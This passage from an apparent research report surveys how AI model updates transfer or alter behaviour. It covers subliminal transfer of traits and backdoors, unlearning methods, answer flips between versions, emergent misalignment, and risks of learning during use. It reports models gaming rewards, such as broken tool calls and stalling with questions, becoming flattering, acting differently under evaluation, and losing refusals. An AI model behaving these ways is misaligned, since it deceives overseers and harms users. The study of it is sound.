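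*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students acquired more serious traits in the same way, namely capabilities and backdoors. Checking only for the teacher's known fault may also miss related ones, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related preferences often increased too, sometimes by more than the preference the teacher had.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on shared starting weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's fine-tuning then changes its weights by a small amount d. The matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on some input then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change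 by:

Δw = ηJᵀJd

Here η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

d·Δw = η|Jd|²

This is never negative, so to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any input can't move the student away from the teacher's changes, and it usually moves the student towards them. The argument can't be used to predict how strongly a given trait will transfer, and it fails if the student starts from different weights, because the student's outputs then depend on its weights differently.

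Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has since shown that it can happen, though it is usually much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. In the table, a run counts as a transfer if the student became more likely to name that animal than every comparison model trained without the preference. The last column gives the median increase among those runs, in percentage points.

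| Models | What teacher and student share | Runs with transfer | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| | Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | The same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| | Random starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
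| | Training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Sharing a pretrained model had by far the largest effect in both families. Sharing only the random starting weights had a noticeable effect for Pythia but not for OLMo. Some runs also showed large effects that are not visible in the medians. In one Pythia run, the preference rose by 61.1 points even though the two models shared neither their starting weights nor their data order.

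*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the weaker transfer between different models. The researchers extracted directions in a model's activations that correspond to a trait. These directions were most useful for predicting text that the same model had written, which suggests that part of the signal is specific to that model.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal transfer is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt. Tang and colleagues did see transfer under full fine-tuning, but in Pythia models with 160 million weights, far smaller than the Qwen model. Subliminal transfer seems to be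 real but unreliable, so a developer can't assume it won't happen.

Transfer through model-written text matters most between models that share a base, because it is strongest there. Suppose a developer finds a fault in version 3, returns to the pretrained base, and builds version 4 partly from text that version 3 wrote. Version 4 doesn't start from version 3's weights, but the fault could still transfer through that text. Training from new random weights should make transfer much weaker, but the developer can rule it out only by leaving out version 3's text.

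### Deleting one record by retraining a small part

Full retraining is an expensive way to remove a single record or skill. Some researchers have therefore designed systems made of separate parts, so that a developer can retrain or discard only the part that holds the unwanted material.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved before that record's slice and retrains from there without the record.

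Suppose a dataset of 100,000 records is split into 10 shards, and each shard is split into five slices of 2,000 records. A shard's model trains once on the first slice, then once on the first two slices together, and so on. It processes 2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 + 8,000 + 10,000 = 30,000 records. The ten models together process 300,000, as many as three passes through the whole dataset would.

Now a person whose record is in the fourth slice of the seventh shard asks the developer to delete it. The other nine models never saw the record and need no change. The developer loads the seventh model's checkpoint from before the fourth slice and repeats the last two steps, which process about 8,000 + 10,000 = 18,000 records. Retraining everything would take about 300,000, nearly 17 times as many. With S shards and R slices, the largest possible saving is:

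S(R + 1)/2

In this example, that is 30-fold, which the developer achieves if the record is in the last slice. The average over all five slices is about 14-fold.

For the deleted record, SISA gives the same guarantee as full retraining if the developer implements it correctly. Bourtoule and colleagues define successful unlearning as producing each possible model with the same probability as if the record had never been in the data, and SISA meets this definition. The guarantee doesn't cover copies or paraphrases of the record in other shards. The record's influence also remains if the separate models all start from a pretrained model that was trained on it.

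The speed-up shrinks when many people ask for deletion, because their records usually fall in different shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss considerably.

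SISA is better suited to removing individual records than whole subjects, whose data may be spread across every shard. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to remove an entire category from image classifiers.

Each new slice in SISA is an in-place update, so the method also shows how to make in-place updating reversible. A developer who saves a checkpoint before every update can remove one by returning to the checkpoint before it and repeating the later updates, as long as the developer has kept the data for them. The older the update, the more training the developer has to repeat.

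### Modules that a developer can take out

FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids even that partial retraining. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text. Each owner of private data can then copy the model's experts and train the copies on that data, while the public model stays frozen. The finished system combines the public model with all the added experts. To withdraw a dataset, the developer removes its expert and the matching router entry.

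Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets that stood in for private collections. When they removed the news expert, the system became worse at writing news, while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. They had kept news articles out of the public text. Otherwise, the public model would have learned about news too, and removing the expert would have deleted only part of what the system had learned about news.

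An expert can leak some of its training data while it is in use. The researchers tried to make several models reproduce 10,000 documents from the maths dataset. They succeeded for 1.6% of the documents with a model trained on that dataset, 0.7% with FlexOlmo, and 0.1% with a public model not trained on it. Removing the expert stops this leakage in the developer's own system, but not in copies that other people have already downloaded.

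FlexOlmo's main drawbacks are its performance and size. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 across the tests, compared with 51.5 for a model trained jointly on all the same data with about twice the computation. When the joint model was limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, it was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3. The full FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion for each token, compared with 7 billion in the original public model. It can also remove only whole datasets. To delete one document, the owner would have to retrain the expert without it.

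### Confining a capability to chosen weights

FlexOlmo works when the unwanted material is already in a separate dataset. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed, is meant for material that is scattered through the training data and that nobody can label perfectly. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training then treats text in three ways:

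- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as unrelated passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a clear label can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved weights become specialised early. When the model trains on an unlabelled text about the subject, it already uses those weights to process the text, so they receive most of the update.

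To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. In one test they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all 144 million tokens through. Larger models leaked less, but the models tested had only 8 million to 64 million weights.

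Shilov and colleagues also used the method in their Wikipedia experiment. The resulting model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the model with the strictest filter and seven times as many as the one treated with RMU. Using the method was equivalent to losing about 5% of the computing power used for training. These models had 254 million weights, too few for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. The researchers also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when someone supplies the missing information in a prompt.

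Selective gradient masking requires training from scratch, so it can't help with an existing model. Jin and colleagues tried to move knowledge into removable parts after pretraining. They added new experts to a mixture-of-experts model and continued training, so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text only the old ones. Then they removed the new experts. On Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the general knowledge score by less than three.

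Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and the shared weights, so Jin and colleagues finished with a light round of RMU. After 250 million tokens of later fine-tuning, the model's score had risen from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the model treated with RMU alone reached 78.3%. But their procedure reattaches the removable experts during this fine-tuning and removes them again at the end, so the result may not show what would happen if users fine-tuned the public version.

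All these designs require the developer to identify the unwanted material, either before training or soon enough to move it. They can do this for a person's records, a licensed dataset or a field of science. But a habit such as flattery or deceit may not come from any identifiable set of documents. In that case, the developer has no expert to remove and no documents to filter out, and can only train the model to behave differently, which may suppress the habit without removing it.

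## Predictability: how well the old version forecasts the new one

How well test results for one version carry over to the next depends on how closely the two versions' answers match, how much chance affects the outcome of a training run, and whether anyone can forecast what a particular update will do. These factors can vary independently. For example, a developer may get almost the same result every time they repeat a training run without having predicted it.

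### Right answers that turn wrong

The negative flip rate measures how much an update breaks. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, define it over N test cases:

negative flip rate = (cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong) / N

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The old version answered 900 correctly. If the two versions' errors are independent, the new version gets 8% of those 900 wrong, so 72 right answers turn wrong. It also corrects 92 of the old version's 100 errors, for a net gain of 20. A different update could reach the same 92% accuracy by correcting 25 errors and breaking only 5 right answers. The negative flip rate would then be 0.5% instead of 7.2%.

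Accuracy scores are not enough to distinguish these updates. They show only that corrections outnumber new errors (negative flips) by 20, and there could be anywhere from 0 to 80 negative flips.

Echterhoff and colleagues measured flips between successive open models. For each task, they trained one LoRA adapter on the old base model and another on the new one, using the same procedure. The last column of the table shows what the flip rate would have been if the two versions' errors had been independent.

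| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag (language understanding) | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| | GSM8K (school maths) | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 15.3% |
| | GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The old version's results helped predict the new version's. In every row, answers flipped much less often than they would have if the two versions' results were independent. But more than one in ten of Llama's answers on HellaSwag still went from right to wrong, even though its overall accuracy barely changed.

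Researchers don't all calculate the rate the same way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old version got right, not by all cases. This raises the rate only slightly if the old version was accurate, but a lot if it was weak. On GSM8K, the Llama update turned 8.5% of all answers from right to wrong, which was more than a third of the answers Llama 1 had got right.

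### Real changes and noise

Some flips are noise, because a model that samples its words at random can answer the same question differently each time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, allowed for this by asking each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, while answers became reliably worse on 10.3% of questions and reliably better on 11.0%. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while answers became reliably worse on 12.7% of questions and reliably better on 15.3%. Among the questions that reliably changed, the median change was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

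The losses also clustered by subject. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, although each improved in the other three subjects. A law firm that switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher average could have gotten worse legal answers.

Cacioli reports that Qwen's losses were within what chance could produce, but his figures are consistent with a test that randomised only the direction of each change, which can't show that the changes themselves were noise. He also gives the share of worsened Llama questions as 10.3% in one place but counts 270 of them, or 13.5%, in another. Despite these problems, his comparison with ordinary testing is a useful warning. Asking each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes in Llama, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were within the noise.

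Returning to an old version also causes flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements wrong, while moving back made 21.8% of the new model's correct judgements wrong. An operator who has adapted to a new version therefore can't assume a rollback is harmless.

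### Which answers flip

Many flips probably involve answers that the old model only narrowly got right. If a model gives the right option a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, an update that shifts two percentage points from one to the other reverses the answer. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) gives a similar explanation for image classifiers. Adding new categories at each update shrinks the margins between existing ones, so a slight shift in a boundary can overturn previously correct answers.

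Low confidence in the old model helps predict flips, where a right answer becomes wrong after an update, on multiple-choice questions, but it does little better than guessing on programming problems. Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so guessing scores 0.5. Low confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and between 0.44 and 0.64 on the programming problems in HumanEval. A program can fail because of one bad line even when the model is confident overall.

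Comparing the two versions' probabilities for the same text often worked better for code and difficult maths, but no measure was best for every task and update. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples they describe. The old model fixed some flips but also got questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

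Developers can instead try to prevent flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a "compatibility adapter" on the new model. Where the adapted model predicted the next token correctly, they trained it to match the new model, and elsewhere they trained it to match the old one. For the Llama update, this reduced negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. The higher accuracy explains part of the reduction, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer opportunities for negative flips. On GSM8K, the negative flip rate fell only from 8.5% to 7.6%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the adapter could carry the old model's biases into the new one.

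None of these experiments shows whether incremental updating causes fewer flips than full retraining. They compare public releases, which usually differ in several ways at once, and it's often unclear whether a release started from its predecessor's weights. According to the dimensions Sheng and Lu list, Gemma 2 has wider layers than Gemma 1.1, so its developers can't simply have trained the same weights further, but Llama 3.1 has the same width as Llama 3 and could have been made either way. A proper test would both update and fully retrain the same old model on the same data, then count the flips in each result.

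### Repeating the same training run

Training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines a new model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Researchers can measure how much the seed affects the result by repeating a run with different seeds and changing nothing else.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers in this way. They also fine-tuned 30 larger BiT classifiers from a single pretrained checkpoint, varying the seed and how they set the starting values. They tested all the models on ordinary ImageNet images, on distorted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between models, in percentage points.

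| | ResNet-50, trained from scratch | BiT, fine-tuned from one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on images with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Disagreement between two models on ordinary images | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement between two models on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

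Models of the same type had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. But two ResNet models disagreed on about one ordinary image in six, and the ResNet models' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many solutions are equally good by the training data and the standard test, so which one the developer gets depends on chance.

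The BiT models, which shared a checkpoint, disagreed less than the ResNet models, partly because they made fewer errors. Their disagreement was also lower relative to the average error rate, at 46% of that rate on ordinary images compared with 66% for the ResNet models. This suggests that a shared base makes results more repeatable, but it isn't a controlled test because the two types of model also differ in size and design.

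Models fine-tuned from the same base can still differ in ways a standard test misses. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. Their results varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic using that camera could have received a better or worse model by chance, and the standard test wouldn't have shown which.

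Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but individual answers were less so. Fully trained models with different seeds agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If the models pick each option equally often on four-option questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of them.

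They also compared each model's final answers with those of its own earlier checkpoints. By about step 10,000 of 143,000, a checkpoint agreed with the final model roughly as well as a finished model from another seed did, and agreement kept rising after that. This is some of the most direct evidence that continuing from existing weights preserves individual answers better than starting again. It comes from small models that kept training on the same collection of text, so it may overstate the advantage for an update with very different data.

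Occasionally a whole training run goes wrong. Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Statistics of their weights showed warning signs long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could predict final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 steps. A developer who retrains from scratch takes this risk each time.

Fixing the seed helps a developer reproduce an old run, but it doesn't make the next version predictable. The next version trains on different data, which changes the weights from the first steps onwards.

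### Why related versions can often be averaged

A shared base has another advantage, which is that a developer can often blend two versions by averaging their weights:

w(t) = (1 − t)w_old + t·w_new

The old version is at t = 0, the new one is at t = 1, and the midpoint is at t = 0.5. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two versions lie in a connected low-loss region. D'Amour and colleagues mention earlier work on such connections, some of it on averaging models.

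Versions trained from one base often have this property because they start at the same point and don't move far. Near a good solution, the loss is often shaped roughly like a bowl, and the loss along a straight line between two points in a bowl never exceeds the higher of the losses at those points. Two models trained from different random weights may end up in separate bowls with a ridge between them.

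A network with two weights shows the difference. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should return the input unchanged. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this perfectly, but their midpoint, (0, 0), returns zero for every input. Suppose instead that two versions fine-tuned from (1, 1) end at (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25). Both are still perfect, and their midpoint, (1.025, 1.025), returns about 1.05 times the input. Large networks have far more equivalent solutions like (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because swapping internal nodes along with their weights doesn't change the output.

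Averaging lets a developer weaken an update without further training. They can test the blends at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and choose one that keeps most of the improvement with fewer flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites work by Schumann and colleagues that used this method to reduce negative flips while preserving the new model's gains. The midpoint between the old model and a fully retrained one would probably be useless. The developer could still combine the two models' answers, but would have to keep both running.

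Low loss along the line doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on every input, because the loss is an average over particular data. The retinal models also came from a single base but still differed on images from the unfamiliar camera.

### Small updates with wide effects

A small update can have a large effect, even if related versions generally stay close together. Emergent misalignment is the best-known example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world in answers to unrelated questions, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. This happened in 20% of answers to eight questions that the researchers had picked because they gave interesting results, and in 6% of answers to 48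 questions chosen in advance.

The update doesn't need to be obviously large. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites experiments that produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible. Additive updating therefore offers no protection while the adapter is on.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is. They trained LoRA adapters for GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples, comparing insecure code with secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

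GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds tested. Three more did so with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between insecure and secure training was 2.06 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and a statistically insignificant 0.99 with the other. Knowing the model and the data was therefore not always enough to forecast the result. Both models with consistent effects had more than 200 billion weights, so a developer who tries an update on a small model first could miss the problem.

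The misalignment usually appeared late in training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment. Across the seven cases where misalignment occurred, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average, but only 75% in one case. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. Their method seems practical, but the developer has to know what to look for. They found each stopping point by testing for misalignment throughout training, and a developer who tested only coding ability would have had no reason to stop.

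### How far these effects can be forecast

The pattern of misalignment can be partly predicted before training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the original model on the planned training prompts and averaged its internal activations to get a central point for the dataset. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that point. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to it tended to produce the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

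Li and colleagues grouped prompts at similar distances, up to 20 at a time, and correlated the group averages, using the best layer for each model. This makes the result look stronger than a forecast for single prompts would be. The method estimates where harmful behaviour will appear once a dataset has caused it, but not whether an apparently innocent dataset will cause any.

In their other experiments, rewriting training examples from requests for advice into programming tasks, or the reverse, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5% even though the content stayed the same. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning carry information about its alignment scores afterwards.

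Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model already contains. Li and colleagues reject this, partly because prompting a model to adopt an evil persona doesn't produce the same relationship with distance. Others point to the intentions implied by the data, or to the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as open, because experiments with different models and training methods can't directly test the explanations against each other.

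Forecasts of general forgetting are uncertain too. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the old and new models predicted how much a model forgot overall, but Sheng and Lu cite later work that found the measure's predictive value limited and inconsistent. The order of training adds more uncertainty, as the experiments on retaining refusals showed.

### Two surprises at OpenAI

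Commercial models can also change in unexpected ways. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. Testing each change separately might not have revealed the problem.

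OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit came from a reward meant to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. This reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

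OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI suggests that training on the model's outputs can reinforce such a habit, and it found many examples with goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the new model had the habit even though it launched without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

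The goblins were harmless and easy to count. Overconfidence could spread in the same way if a reward slightly favoured it, but counting a single word would not detect it.

### Forty small updates

The effects of small updates can add up. Suppose a developer releases 40 updates, each of which changes 0.5% of a model's answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. Anyone who compares each version only with the one before it will see 99.5% agreement every time. But if every update changes different answers, the final version disagrees with the original on 40 × 0.5% = 20% of the questions.

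If the changes are random and independent, some answers will change twice and return to their original values. Let p be the share of answers that each update changes, and d the share that currently differ from the original. The next update changes d to:

d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p

The first term counts the differing answers that stay as they are, and the second counts the matching answers that change. Starting from d = 0, the share after n updates is:

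d = ½[1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ]

With p = 0.005 and n = 40, this is ½(1 − 0.99⁴⁰), or about 16.6%. The total could also be zero, because if every update reverses the same 0.5% of answers, those answers return to their original values after every second update. Comparing neighbouring versions gives 99.5% agreement in all of these cases, so it can't show whether a model has drifted a long way or not at all.

The same arithmetic limits the advantage of incremental updating. If one full retraining would change 10% of the answers, incremental updates that each changed a random 0.5% would exceed that total after 23 updates. At Cursor's fastest reported pace of one release every five hours, that would take less than five days. A system that learns during use is even harder to forecast, because its developer doesn't know in advance what it will learn from.

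Developers need to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. Comparing it with the predecessor helps them find which update caused a change, while the fixed reference shows how much the model has changed in total. The reference can be a saved set of answers from the last version that had a full safety evaluation. Outside users can keep one too, even without access to the weights. Cacioli cites a comparison of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 in which accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

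The test has to be large enough to detect slow drift. On 1,000 questions, a 0.5% change is only five answers, which random variation could hide unless the developer asks each question several times. Where correct answers exist, the developer should record those too, because a new version can match the reference by repeating its mistakes. Some changes will be deliberate, and the reference will eventually need replacing. But a developer who replaces it with every release is back to comparing each version only with the previous one, so a new reference should have to pass the same full evaluation as the old one.

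## Learning during use: who chooses what is learned, and when

A developer can compare a new version with a fixed reference only if there is time before people use it. A system that learns during use may change between conversations. Some researchers therefore argue that the timing of an update matters more for safety than the method.

Their argument starts from the fact that a safety test covers only the version tested. A system that learns in use changes after that test, and if every user has a separate copy, nobody can retest every copy after every update. Tests before release therefore become less informative as the system learns, whether it stores new material in its old weights, an adapter or a notes file.

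In a February 2026 talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan considers a world in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Chan also warns that a system that repeatedly faces the same tests may adapt to them, improving its scores without becoming safer.

### A coding assistant that learns from its users

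In his January 2026 account for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez illustrates the argument with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

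Barez describes several ways the evaluation could go out of date over six months without anyone attacking the system. CodeBot might learn about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also pick up on the formal phrasing evaluators tend to use, and behave more cautiously with them than with ordinary users.

Over thousands of conversations, legitimate users could also lead CodeBot to refuse less and less. Suppose CodeBot refuses 1,000 requests for help with breaking into a computer system, and every user objects. Of the users, 950 are security professionals who have permission to test the system and 50 are criminals. If CodeBot gives in, all of them are satisfied, so training on user satisfaction would reward compliance every time and wouldn't teach the model to distinguish the two groups.

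CodeBot is hypothetical, so the example doesn't show how far a real system would drift. The closest evidence about changes to weights comes from fine-tuning before release. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that fine-tuning on three harmless tasks made two models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Learning during use would probably involve smaller steps and more varied data, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

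The evidence about external stores is more direct. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent built on a large Qwen model before and after it accumulated strategies from its own earlier work. The agent read these strategies as part of its input, and its weights did not change. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell by 45%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

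This result supports the claim about timing, because even a purely additive update weakened the agent's refusals. But the method still matters for repair, because an operator can restore the original agent by deleting the stored strategies, whereas a change to the weights is harder to undo.

"Timing" also combines who selects the training data with whether anyone tests an update before users receive it, and these can vary independently. Cursor, for example, has given up much of its control over Composer's training data by learning from live users, but it still tests each checkpoint before release.

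### What companies have deployed by late 2026

Memory features are the most common form of learning during use. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database and consults it when needed, while its weights stay frozen. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, treats persistent records as a form of continual learning too. Its introduction gives the example of CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md, text files in which coding agents keep what they have learned for later sessions.

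Cursor goes further by changing the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues first used their method on Tab, the company's code-completion model, and then on Composer. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning for deployed systems, puts Tab's update cycle at 1.5 to 2 hours. In a live comparison, the method increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These figures measure usefulness, and Jackson and colleagues report no results on harmful requests. The only test of new checkpoints they name is CursorBench.

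No major laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model whose main weights change while it serves users. In January 2026, Transformer described deployed frontier models as frozen, and no clear public counterexample had emerged by early October. This applies only to released products, because companies don't disclose everything they run internally.

Researchers have built prototypes of models that learn during use. Google's Titans design places a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module changes its own weights in real time when something unexpected happens. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Hope, a later Google prototype whose parts update at different speeds. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service for deployed language-model agents.

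Forecasts of when such systems will reach the market vary widely. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Barez, writing the same month, thought continual learning at scale was still a long way off for frontier models.

### How a system's goals might change

Subramani and colleagues are more worried that learning in use could change what an agent is trying to achieve than that it could make the agent lose a particular behaviour, such as a refusal. In the third post of their sequence, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they describe three ways this might happen.

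**The developer no longer selects the training data.** Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. An agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job rewards. Subramani and colleagues compare this to how a person who bills by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

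Cursor has seen a mild version of this problem. Its Composer model uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

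These are real examples of unwanted habits learned from use. A habit that the reward favours might also become a lasting goal that the agent pursues elsewhere, but this is conjecture. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes behaviour on unrelated questions, gives it some support.

**The agent reflects on its values and systematises them.** Subramani and colleagues take the idea of value systematisation from Richard Ngo, who uses it to describe how an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. A person might begin with common-sense morality, notice that many of its rules promote welfare, and become a utilitarian who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The new value leads to the same actions as the old ones in most ordinary cases but can lead to very different actions in unusual ones.

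Several things could prompt an agent to reflect on its values. Its goals might conflict, as when an honest answer would also be harmful, so that it has to rank them. It might face situations that its instructions don't clearly cover. A new belief about the world could also undermine an old value. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. Developers may even encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

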